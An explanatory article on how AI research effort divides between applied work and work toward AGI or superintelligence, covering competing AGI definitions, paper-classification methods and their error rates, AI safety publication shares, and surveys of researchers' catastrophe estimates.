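# How AI research effort divides between practical applications and general or superintelligent systems, and how many researchers fear a catastrophe

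## What counts as applied AI work, and what counts as work on general or superintelligent AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things that ordinarily take human intelligence, such as recognising a face or translating a letter. Some teams want a program that finds tumours in scans, or one that forecasts how much electricity a city will use tomorrow. Others want a machine that can do nearly everything a person can do by thinking, and perhaps much more. Any count of how the field's effort divides between these goals depends on where the counter draws the line between them, and people draw it in very different places.

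Applied AI work is research or development that aims to solve a particular practical problem, such as one involving tumours or electricity. A general-purpose AI system can do many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each. The main example today is the large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text and can then summarise a contract or write computer code on request. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at least as well as people across most intellectual tasks, although definitions differ on nearly every part of this. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human experts in nearly every intellectual field. A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose models. The usual examples are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

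A system that can attempt almost any task but does most of them badly is general-purpose AI but not AGI, though the two are easily confused. General-purpose systems clearly exist, but whether AGI exists depends on how it is defined.

### Three definitions of AGI

In its charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on paid work and excludes even a clever machine if it needs constant human direction. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, object that some tasks requiring intelligence, such as artistic ones, have no clear price. They also note that a machine might be able to do a job but never earn money from it for legal or social reasons, so a financial test can measure adoption rather than ability.

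OpenAI's wording also varies. Another of its pages, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work. In *Our principles* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman kept the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but did not define AGI.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid that classifies AI systems by generality and performance. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. An "emerging" system performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the requirements for the higher levels as the 90th percentile, the 99th percentile,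 and performance above every human. A general system reaches a level only when it meets that level's standard on most cognitive tasks.

On this grid, Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" is the closest match for most existing definitions, while the definition in OpenAI's charter is nearer the 99th percentile. In September 2023 they placed ChatGPT and its competitors at the lowest level of AGI, "Emerging AGI". More recently, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also mostly from Google DeepMind, describes current models as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough for AGI.

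Nobody can yet place a system on the grid with much precision. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up from the same company, says that existing tests miss much of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts a different objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who argue that a choice between "narrow" and "general" is too crude because breadth comes in degrees, and who propose five. That seems right, and it means that anyone counting projects has to choose a cutoff on a continuum.

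The third definition is of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term used by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly since 2016. In the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, not what people adopt.

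| | Charter of OpenAI | "Competent AGI" of Morris and colleagues | HLMI, in Grace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks | Most economically valuable work | Most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | Every task, unless being human is the advantage |
| Standard | Better than humans | At least the median skilled adult | Better and cheaper than human workers |
| Physical tasks | Unclear | Not necessary | Not excluded |
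| Must people actually use it? | Unclear | No | No |

HLMI is by far the hardest of these definitions to satisfy, because it uses "every" rather than "most" and excludes a machine that does excellent work but costs more than a person.

Small changes in wording have large effects on experts' forecasts. AI Impacts also asks about the "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Although this sounds nearly the same as HLMI, researchers in the latest round gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2042 and full automation an even chance only by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site. Grace and colleagues found an even wider gap in 2023 and said they did not know what caused it. In a report from the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence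 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat AGI as a family of related concepts rather than one threshold. They add that people who agree on the definition and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

Superintelligence has fewer competing definitions, but these too differ in how capable a system must be. For Genewein and colleagues, a superintelligent system would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. It would also have to do this in virtually every field. They explicitly exclude AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain.

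### Why official research categories do not settle it

Governments already sort research for their statistics, and it would be convenient if their categories answered the question. The standard guide is the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), from an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that sets common statistical rules. It has three categories:

- Basic research is work done primarily to acquire new knowledge, "without any particular application or use in view".
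- Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but with a specific practical aim.
- Experimental development uses existing knowledge, and adds to it, in order to make new products or processes or improve old ones.

Basic research, applied research and experimental development differ in the expected use of their results. For hard cases, the OECD suggests also asking how soon someone could apply the results and in how many fields. It gives an example of each category from computing. Studying the properties of general algorithms for large amounts of real-time data is basic research. Working out how spammers operate, in order to reduce spam, is applied research. A start-up that turns researchers' code into a marketing product is doing experimental development.

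"Applied research" and "applied AI work" belong to different schemes, and a project's category in one doesn't determine its category in the other. The person studying those real-time algorithms may have no connection with AGI, but the work is still basic research. A frontier AI company that trains a better version of a chatbot it already sells is doing experimental development, because it is improving an existing product, even if it regards every new version as a step towards AGI. Altman describes building products this way, as something the mission requires. More exploratory work on general intelligence could count as what the OECD calls oriented basic research, which has no specific use in view but is expected to build a broad base of knowledge for solving future problems. AGI work can therefore fall into any of the three categories, alongside work unrelated to AGI.

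Some AI work does not count as research and development. The OECD requires an activity to be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. It counts new or more efficient algorithms that rest on new techniques, but not business software that a firm builds with known methods and existing tools. A retailer that adds a ready-made language model to its website is doing applied AI work in the ordinary sense, but official research statistics may not include it.

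### Three ways to sort a project

A counter who wants to separate applied from general work therefore needs some other rule, and there are three reasonable candidates.

The easiest way to classify a project is to accept the aim stated in its abstract or grant application. This is similar to the OECD's "expected use", and it can cover many projects because the text already exists. But people write their aims to suit their audience. A medical funder wants to hear about patients, and an investor may prefer to hear about AGI.

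One can instead classify research by the kind of system it produces, regardless of what people say about it. The two columns of the DeepMind grid roughly separate systems that can do many kinds of task without being rebuilt from those that can't. But a lot of research produces only a method or a measurement, not a system.

The last rule classifies a project by whether it is expected to make general-purpose systems more capable or cheaper to build. This is probably the most relevant of the three rules for anyone concerned about where AI is heading. It is also the hardest to apply, because it requires a forecast.

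The five projects below show how much the classification depends on the criterion chosen. Each project's stated aim comes from its own description, and is listed as "general" if that description names general or human-level AI as a goal.

| Project | Stated aim | System produced | Effect on general capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour detector | Applied | Narrow | Negligible |
| Protein-structure model | Applied | Narrow | Probably small |
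| Cheaper training algorithm | Neither | None | General |
| Customer-service chatbot built on a language model | Applied | General | Negligible |
| Coding agent | Applied | General | General |
| General share | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

A tumour detector counts as applied work because it is built to read scans, and improving it does nothing for language models. A protein-structure model also counts as applied work. Its contribution to general AI is probably small, but that is a guess, since a technique that works on proteins might later prove useful elsewhere.

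The training algorithm is more awkward. Suppose it cuts the computing needed to train any large model to a third, and its inventors say only that they want training to cost less. They name no practical problem and no grand ambition, and they have built no system, so the first two rules have nowhere to put it. Under the third it is the clearest case of the five. Genewein and colleagues explain why: a more efficient algorithm has the same effect as a larger stock of hardware. They estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year, that spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and that algorithms become about 3 times more efficient. These gains multiply:

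1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

One estimate, rounded down, is tenfold growth a year in "effective compute", the computing power available after allowing for better algorithms. Without those improvements, growth would be 3.75-fold a year. Someone who invents better algorithms and never mentions AGI may therefore contribute more to it than many people who do mention it.

The chatbot is nearly the reverse, a general model put to a narrow use. It is there to help customers track parcels, and its makers claim nothing more for it, but the same model could as easily be used to discuss Roman history. Someone who sorts work by system will call this general AI. That is defensible but slightly absurd, because the retailer only wrote some instructions and connected the model to a database of orders, which did nothing to make the model more general.

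A coding agent is a program that writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with little supervision. Under the third rule it counts as work on general AI, even if its makers sell it simply as a tool for programmers, because AI research involves a great deal of programming. OpenAI called one such model, GPT-5.3-Codex, "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself", in a remark quoted by Sarma and colleagues. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* predicts that within a few years AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress. OpenAI is describing products it sells, so its statements support the classification but don't prove it.

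The second and third rules both give a share of 40%, but only the coding agent is on both lists. Counting a project as general if it meets either rule would give three out of five. The first rule gives zero, but that result depends on where the counter looks for a project's aim. If one company with AGI in its charter ran the same five projects, and the counter took the aim from the charter instead of the project descriptions, all five would count as general, including the tumour detector.

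The general share also depends on whether projects are counted equally or weighted by cost. If the coding agent cost ten times as much as each of the other projects, the general share under either of the last two rules would rise from 40% by number of projects to 79% by money. A count of papers and a count of dollars can therefore differ widely and both be correct.

Some people think AGI is already here, which further complicates the distinction. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that leading language models qualified, because generality is what matters and these models had it. Morris and colleagues replied that generality without reliable performance is not enough. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) notes a newer claim that AGI has arrived, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has speculated similarly,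 citing the coding skill of her company's own model. About a fifth of the researchers in a small Cybernews poll agreed that AGI exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

For someone who holds this view, the parcel chatbot is an application of AGI, the next version of the coding agent is AGI research, and a great deal of ordinary product work counts as work on AGI. For someone who uses the HLMI definition, neither product is close to AGI, and work on it counts only if it helps to build something much better. More evidence about what the products can do may not settle this disagreement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives the example of a research team that claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. The two sides largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether to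 call it general intelligence.

### Reading a survey of AI researchers

Sorting projects shows what researchers work on, but learning what they fear requires asking them, and the resulting statistics are easy to misread. In discussions of these fears, existential risk means the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Catastrophic risk is broader and covers any very large-scale harm, including harm that humanity would survive and recover from.

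For the latest AI Impacts survey, answered in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the organisers emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in 2023 at six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). This list is the survey's sampling frame, and anyone outside it had no chance to answer. Frontier AI companies now publish less at those venues, and Portfolio reports that the organisers think these companies' staff are probably under-represented.

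The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. Here 2,052 people did, or about 10%, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed those they had invited by mistake. A 10% response rate would be enough if the people who answered were just like those who didn't. If the two groups differ, the results can be skewed, an error called non-response bias. For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers are worried about AI. If 20% of the worried researchers reply and only 7.5% of the others do, the survey gets 40 worried answers and 60 unworried ones. The response rate is 10%, and 40% of respondents are worried, compared with 20% of all the researchers. If the unworried were more likely to reply, the survey would understate the worried share.

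Survey results can depend heavily on who chooses to take part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk at Harvard University whose audience estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable loss of power, answering a question adapted from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The audience's average answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI and extinction, so it was not a random sample, but the wording also differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart.

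The choice of average also matters. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. If five researchers put the risk at 1%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 60%, the median is 10% but the mean is 18.2%, because the 60% answer raises the mean without changing the median. Portfolio reports a similar gap in the real survey, with a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% on its general question about extinction or a similar loss of power. Both figures are correct, so a writer can choose the higher one to alarm readers or the lower one to reassure them.

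The last distinction, between the probability a person gives and the share of people who hold a view, causes the most trouble. The mean of 18.3% is an average of the probabilities researchers gave, not the share of researchers who expect a catastrophe. When the organisers combined three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave the worst outcomes a chance of at least 10%. That does not make the chance 51% or mean that half the field thinks disaster is likely. The 51% includes anyone who answered exactly 10%, which is odds of nine to one against.

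## What share of AI papers is about applications, and what share about general intelligence?

Most AI papers apply the technology to a practical or scientific problem. In one sample from across the sciences, about five in six of the genuine AI papers did so. Only one or two papers in a thousand mention AGI or a similar idea by name. Papers about large language models fall in between. Their number has grown quickly, and they made up almost a fifth of the papers at five leading AI conferences in 2025.

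All these shares are rough estimates. Researchers publish hundreds of thousands of AI papers a year, too many to read, so anyone sorting them has to rely on a search or a computer program, and both make many mistakes.

### Three ways to sort papers

The simplest method is a keyword search. *Oil & Water?* (2024), a study of how AI has spread through the sciences, labelled a paper "AI-engaged" if its abstract contained at least one term from a list. The researchers started the list with obvious terms such as "machine learning", expanded it using papers from the AI sections of a preprint server (a website where people post work before peer review), and had experts check the result.

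A keyword search like this can count papers that have little to do with AI, such as a study of hospital waiting times that mentions machine learning once, and it misses AI papers that use other terms. Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, warn that keyword lists take a long time to build and can go out of date. A list from 2017, for example, would probably have left out "large language model".

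Keyword search works particularly badly for AGI. A search for the term would miss the cheaper training algorithm among the five projects above, because its inventors never mention AGI. It would also count a lawyer's paper on whether an AGI could own property, though that paper does no work towards building one.

Databases of research papers also sort their contents into subject categories. Web of Science, one of the biggest, has a category called "Artificial Intelligence", and it generally gives an article the category of the journal that published it. A count of this category therefore mostly measures what AI journals publish, and would leave out a paper on a tumour detector in a radiology journal. There is no category for AGI.

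A trained classifier is a program that learns to identify relevant papers from a sample that people have read and labelled, then labels the rest. It can recognise a relevant paper that contains none of the expected keywords. But because it looks for papers similar to those the labellers accepted, it applies any oddity in their definition to millions of other papers, and it may miss a topic that emerged after they finished labelling.

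Lu, Tang and Zhou (2023), in *An Ensemble Approach for Research Article Identification*, tested all three methods on the same 4,000 articles. Two computer science students had labelled the articles by reading their titles and abstracts, with an AI expert settling disagreements, and half were about AI. The team's own classifier used a language model trained on scientific text to estimate from the title and abstract how likely an article was to be about AI. Other programs checked the article's subject categories and keywords, and a final program combined the results.

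Sensitivity is the share of relevant papers that a search finds, and specificity is the share of irrelevant papers that it leaves out. Precision is the share of the papers it flags that are relevant. Lu and colleagues reported sensitivity and precision, and specificity can be calculated from those two figures because their sample was split evenly between relevant and irrelevant papers.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
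|---|---|---|---|
| Subject category | 33% | 98% | 93% |
| Keyword search | 67% | 99% | 98% |
| Trained classifier | 97% | 91% | 92% |

The subject category missed two-thirds of the AI papers. For articles published from 2013 to 2022, the category contained 192,067 papers and the keyword search found 662,844. The classifier found about 1.04 million, judging by the overlaps that Lu and colleagues report. The number of AI papers in one database over one decade can therefore differ more than fivefold, depending on the method.

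The missing papers are probably more often about applications, because work that applies AI to medicine or engineering often appears in medical or engineering journals. A count that relies on the AI category will therefore tend to understate applications.

### Correcting for search errors

Someone who knows the sensitivity and specificity of a search can correct its result. Epidemiologists do the same when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose that a share *p* of all papers is relevant. The search flags those papers at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and it wrongly flags the others at a rate of 1 − specificity:

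flagged share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here is an example with invented figures. A search for papers on general intelligence flags 2% of all AI papers. It finds only 40% of the relevant papers, because many of them never use the expected words, and it wrongly flags 0.5% of the other papers.

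(0.02 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.40 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.395 ≈ 0.038

The true share is about 3.8%, nearly double the 2% that the search flagged. In a collection of 100,000 papers, about 3,797 would be relevant. The search would find 1,519 of them and wrongly flag 481 others, for a total of 2,000.

For a rare subject, the estimated share depends heavily on the specificity, because almost all papers are irrelevant and even a tiny error rate among them produces a lot of false hits. If the specificity in this example were 100%, the true share would be 5%. If it were 98%, the true share would be zero, because false hits alone would account for every paper flagged.

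Precision can mislead for the same reason. Lu and colleagues' classifier had a precision of 92% in a test where half the papers were about AI. If only 5% were, and its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, its precision would fall to about 36%. That estimate is probably too low, because the non-AI papers in the test came from a broad search for AI-like terms and were unusually hard to reject. Still, precision on an evenly balanced test is a poor guide to how a program will perform on the whole literature.

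Precision is more useful if someone measures it on a random sample of the real collection. Aiken and colleagues, who work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), did this for papers on the development of large language models. They gave each paper's title and abstract to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and asked for a one-sentence summary. They then had the model decide from the summary whether the paper was relevant. This found 58,764 papers published since 2010, with a precision of 88% and a sensitivity of 100% on the sample that they had labelled by hand. The corrected number is easy to work out:

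58,764 × 0.88 / 1.00 ≈ 51,700

All of this assumes that someone can read a sample and tell which papers are relevant. Two careful readers might label the same sample very differently for "work towards AGI", and no correction will fix that disagreement.

### How many papers are about applications

*Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023) provides the most direct evidence. In a random sample of 100 papers that mentioned at least one AI-related phrase, 14 were in core AI fields, such as machine learning and computer vision, 69 were applications of AI, and 17 seemed to be false positives. Excluding the false positives, 83% of the papers were applications.

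With such a small sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 90%. The sample also predates much of the boom in language models. "Core AI" is much broader than work on general intelligence. For example, a paper on better face recognition counts as core because it belongs to computer vision, though many people would call it applied. If anything, this classification makes the applied share too low.

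Digital Science, the company behind the research database Dimensions, divides AI papers differently. In *Research on artificial intelligence*, Draux classes two of the database's field codes as "basic" AI (artificial intelligence and machine learning) and four as "applied" (computational biology, computational mathematics, computational chemistry and computational psychology). She reports totals only for all six codes together. The United States produced over 772,000 of the papers, or 30%, which implies a world total of roughly 2.6 million over about a decade to 2023.

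Even with separate totals, the four applied codes would be a poor measure of applied AI. In a later analysis, *Fragmentation of AI research*, Draux found that less than 10% of the citations in computational chemistry papers went to work in AI or machine learning. Much of that field is probably chemistry done on computers without AI. None of the four codes obviously covers a program that reads scans or forecasts electricity demand.

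CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) publishes counts for individual topics, which are more useful. The figures below cover English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. Three of the four article counts and the share for medicine come from ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, and the rest are calculated. According to ETO, China contributed to 459,932 AI articles, or 25% of the world total, so the total must be about 1.84 million.

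| Topic | Articles | Share of AI articles |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Nearly 200,000 | About 10% |
| Large language models | Over 130,000 | About 7% |
| AI safety | About 56,000 | About 3% |
| Autonomy, including self-driving vehicles | About 23,000 | About 1% |

Medicine, a single area of application, had about 50% more papers than large language models. That may not last, because the number of papers published each year on language models grew by 886% over the period, compared with 213% for medicine.

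These shares can't be added up because an article can belong to more than one topic. An article about a language model that summarises patients' notes, for example, belongs to both of the largest topics. The medical figure is also generous because it can include papers that are mainly about another subject, such as biology. ETO's *Documentation* explains that an article usually counts towards an academic subject if that subject is among its three best matches.

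The total for language models is more than double the 58,764 papers that Aiken and colleagues found in 2024. Newer papers must account for some of the difference. The definition may account for more of it, since Aiken and colleagues looked only for papers on developing such models.

### How many papers are about general intelligence

*Forecasting Artificial General Intelligence for Sustainable Development Goals* (2025) searched titles and abstracts in the Dimensions database for phrases such as "artificial general intelligence", "strong AI", "human level AI" and "machine superintelligence". On 15 January 2025, the search found 2,545 papers published since 2015, or about 250 a year. That total is about 0.14% of the 1.84 million AI articles that ETO's figures imply for a shorter period. The databases differ, so this is a rough estimate, but even if the share were three times as large, it would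 still be below 0.5%.

Many of these papers don't try to build anything. The researchers studied how AGI research relates to the United Nations' development goals, such as better health and education. An automated filter reduced the 2,545 papers to 354, and further checks left 191. The subjects of those 191 included the legal personality of machines, criminal responsibility, medical diagnosis and tutoring. They were chosen for their link to the UN goals, so they aren't typical of the whole collection, but they show how wide a range of work can appear under the name of AGI. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear how far such work reflects an ambition to build AGI.

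The search also missed almost all the work of general-purpose AI developers, because its phrases did not include "large language model". Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) provide a better measure of that work in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*. They analysed 80,814 papers that five leading conferences accepted from 2017 to 2025. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS cover machine learning in general, ACL covers language, and CVPR covers computer vision. The researchers used a program to extract keywords from each paper and counted those containing the phrase "language model".

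There were fewer than 340 such papers a year until 2022. The number rose to 944 in 2023 (8% of that year's papers) and 3,720 in 2025 (19% of 19,800). The 2025 share is far above ETO's 7%, partly because it covers only the latest year and partly because new methods tend to appear at these conferences first.

I doubt that many of the researchers behind this fifth of leading papers would say they were working on general intelligence. Some made language models more capable, while others tested existing models or used them for a particular job. Machine translation shows how the line between applied and general research has blurred. Papers on neural machine translation at ACL peaked at 64 in 2019, and the annual number has been roughly flat since 2022. Papers labelled "large language models" went from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025. Researchers used to build systems specifically for translation, but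 general-purpose models can now do it too. Some applied research has therefore become research on general-purpose systems, even though its practical aim is the same.

The 19% also leaves out papers on general training methods that don't mention language models, so the actual share of papers about general intelligence could be higher or lower.

Sorting these papers by their stated aims would not help much, because machine-learning researchers often give no practical aim. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS and found that only 15% explained how the project met a need in society. Most of the research was about making a method work better, with no particular use in view. The papers are now rather old, the latest being from 2019, but they show why dividing research into "applied" and "AGI" leaves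 so much of it out.

### The share of papers on AI safety

Safety research is a useful test of these methods because ETO has documented its classifier unusually well. It also shows how broadly a research field can be defined.

ETO defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems do what people intend in real conditions, with minimal harmful side effects. This includes attempts to align AI with human values, as well as research on bias, on explaining a program's decisions, and on systems that fail when their surroundings change. A paper on keeping a tumour detector accurate when a hospital buys a new scanner could qualify. The definition excludes most work on public policy.

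CSET staff first labelled a set of articles by hand using the definition, which they revised as they went. The team then wrote simple rules for predicting the labels, such as checking for certain keywords, and kept the rules with a precision of at least 74%. They used those rules to label a much larger set of articles, which took little effort but introduced some errors. The team trained a classifier on that set, tested it on articles left out of its training, and ran it on every English-language AI article in the database.

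ETO last stated the share outright in *Still a drop in the bucket*, which counted about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of AI research. ETO's latest data, in *AI safety*, show 11,829 articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024, which is 21% of the world total. That puts the world total at about 56,000, or 3% of all AI articles. The rise from 2% to 3% may be smaller than it looks, because both figures are rounded and ETO changed its database between them. ETO also warns that the classifier produces false positives.

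About 4.5% of AI articles with American authors are on safety, compared with 1.5% of those with Chinese authors, though ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, found a higher share with a narrower definition. It used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019 by their titles and abstracts. "AI safety" covered only work on the most advanced systems and on systems that pursue the wrong goals, while research on fairness, truthfulness and explanations went into separate classes. The analysis classed 4.2% of the papers as safety research. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS.

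The choice of venue probably explains most of the gap. These three conferences publish much of the research on how advanced models work, while ETO's total includes AI papers from all scientific fields. Safety could accurately be reported as 2% or 8% of AI research, depending on which papers are counted.

### What paper counts miss

Frontier AI companies concentrate on general-purpose systems and seem to be publishing less, so a count of papers may understate research on those systems. Some of the evidence that they are publishing less is weaker than it first appears.

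*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of AI papers funded by industry rose from less than 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020, then declined by 14%. The decline must be relative to the earlier share, which would leave it at about 9.5%. Similarly, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that the share of papers at five AI conferences with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen notably since.

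Companies could have published more papers every year even as they lost share to universities, since the total at the conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied rose from 7,875 papers in 2021 to 14,399 in 2024. "Industry" also includes many firms that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) presents some evidence that the number of public papers on generative AI fell between 2023 and 2024. The fall was particularly steep at Google DeepMind. The study cites reporting that the company may be withholding research for competitive reasons.

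Other frontier companies never published much through academic channels. In a July 2026 preprint, John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his team examined 317 private AI companies worth at least $1 billion. They counted only papers with a company researcher as first or last author, which usually indicates a leading role. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* reports that 166 of the companies had no such paper. In 2025 the 317 companies led 950 of the world's 919,486 AI papers, or about 0.1%. OpenAI has about 4,500 employees, but only eight of its researchers had led five or more papers.

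That is a snapshot, so it can't show a decline, and it excludes Google DeepMind because its parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded. A count of papers is also a poor measure of influence, since OpenAI alone received 39.4% of all citations to the group's papers. Ioannidis and his team counted half as many AI papers worldwide in one year as ETO's figures imply for six years. Growth in the field can't explain a gap that large, so they must have used a much broader definition of an AI paper.

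Companies still announce their work, but Grasso (2026), in *Valgono miliardi, ma non pubblicano ricerche*, describes a shift towards blog posts and technical reports, which most paper counts exclude. These reports can also leave out a lot. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size or training data volume of several of their largest systems. The average score on an index of how much developers reveal about their main models fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The 2025 edition used new criteria and added companies, so the real fall may be smaller.

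Nobody knows how much AI research goes unpublished, and ETO says it cannot tell how including that work would change its figures. It seems fairly clear, though, that the figures understate work on general systems relative to applications, because a university team that builds a tumour detector has every reason to publish it, while a frontier company that finds a cheaper way to train its next model has good reason to keep it secret.

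Including company blogs would capture more of this work, but it makes it more misleading to count every item equally, because a blog post and a paper can represent completely different amounts of work. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), an analysis on a personal website, used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The site's author concedes that counting these items equally is the analysis's biggest fault. The safety share of Anthropic's posts fell over time, for example, but the company may simply have started to write more about its products.

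Ordinary paper counts have the same fault, and costs can differ by far more than the tenfold gap in the earlier coding agent example. Suppose, with invented figures, that 99 applied papers cost $20,000 each and one report on a general-purpose model cost $50 million. General-purpose work would then account for 1% of the papers and 96% of the money.

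## How many organisations and researchers say they are pursuing general intelligence?

A count of organisations can capture some of the work that a count of papers misses, because a company can announce what it is trying to build while keeping its research secret. The most recent attempt at a full count seems to be one from 2020, which found 72 AGI projects. The field has changed so much since then that this total is a poor guide to the present. There is no good count of individual researchers either. The closest substitute is a survey published in 2025, in which 23% of those who answered the question prioritised pursuing AGI directly over designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit.

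### The counts of 2017 and 2020

Two counts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) projects come from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects in 30 countries, using technical surveys, web searches, and the journal and conference papers of the small research community that uses the term AGI. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) drew on more sources and found 72 projects in 37 countries.

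To be on the list, a project had to be working towards AGI, which the researchers defined as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. This definition is looser than the three compared earlier because it sets no level of performance. A project could qualify by describing itself as an AGI project or by trying to build something that people consider AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. It also needed some visible activity in the previous three years, such as a blog post, but it didn't have to report progress, because a team might be doing its research in private.

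Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded teams that work only on hardware or safety methods for AGI, as well as many groups that claimed to be working on AGI but showed little sign of doing so.

Their most important rule was that a team working solely on deep learning and related methods counted only if it explicitly said it was trying to build AGI. Deep learning is the technique behind today's language models, in which large networks of simple artificial neurons learn from examples. The researchers adopted the rule because they were examining projects one by one and there was far too much deep learning to examine. The total is therefore mostly a count by stated aim, and if two teams did identical work, it could include one and leave out the other because only one said it was trying to build AGI.

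The number of projects rose by about 3% in three years, from at least 70 in 2017 to 72. The first survey had found only 45 projects in 2017, which would make the increase 60%. For the second survey, the researchers also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found many more projects that had already existed in 2017.

The wider search also changed the apparent mix of institutions doing AGI research. Some projects belong to two types of institution, so the columns below add up to slightly more than the number of projects.

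| Type of institution | 2017, first search | 2017, wider search | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| University | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Public company | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Non-profit | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| No institution | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Number of projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |

The first search suggested that AGI research in 2017 took place mainly at universities. The second showed private companies far ahead in the same year, because it drew on a database of companies. Universities did lose ground between 2017 and 2020, which Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute mostly to project leaders retiring or moving to other work.

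The United States led 32 of the 72 projects in 2020, or 44%. China led five, the United Kingdom four, and Australia, Canada, Russia and Switzerland three each. The researchers treat 72 as a minimum, partly because they searched mainly in English and may have missed projects in China and elsewhere. Also, six of the projects active in 2017 had no public presence that year, so the 2020 count may have missed a similar number.

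Most of the projects were tiny. The researchers put 30 in the smallest class, with about five or fewer full-time staff, and only four in the largest, with about 50 or more. Those four were OpenAI, DeepMind, and two Swiss-based projects that study and simulate the brain, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The largest projects had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest.

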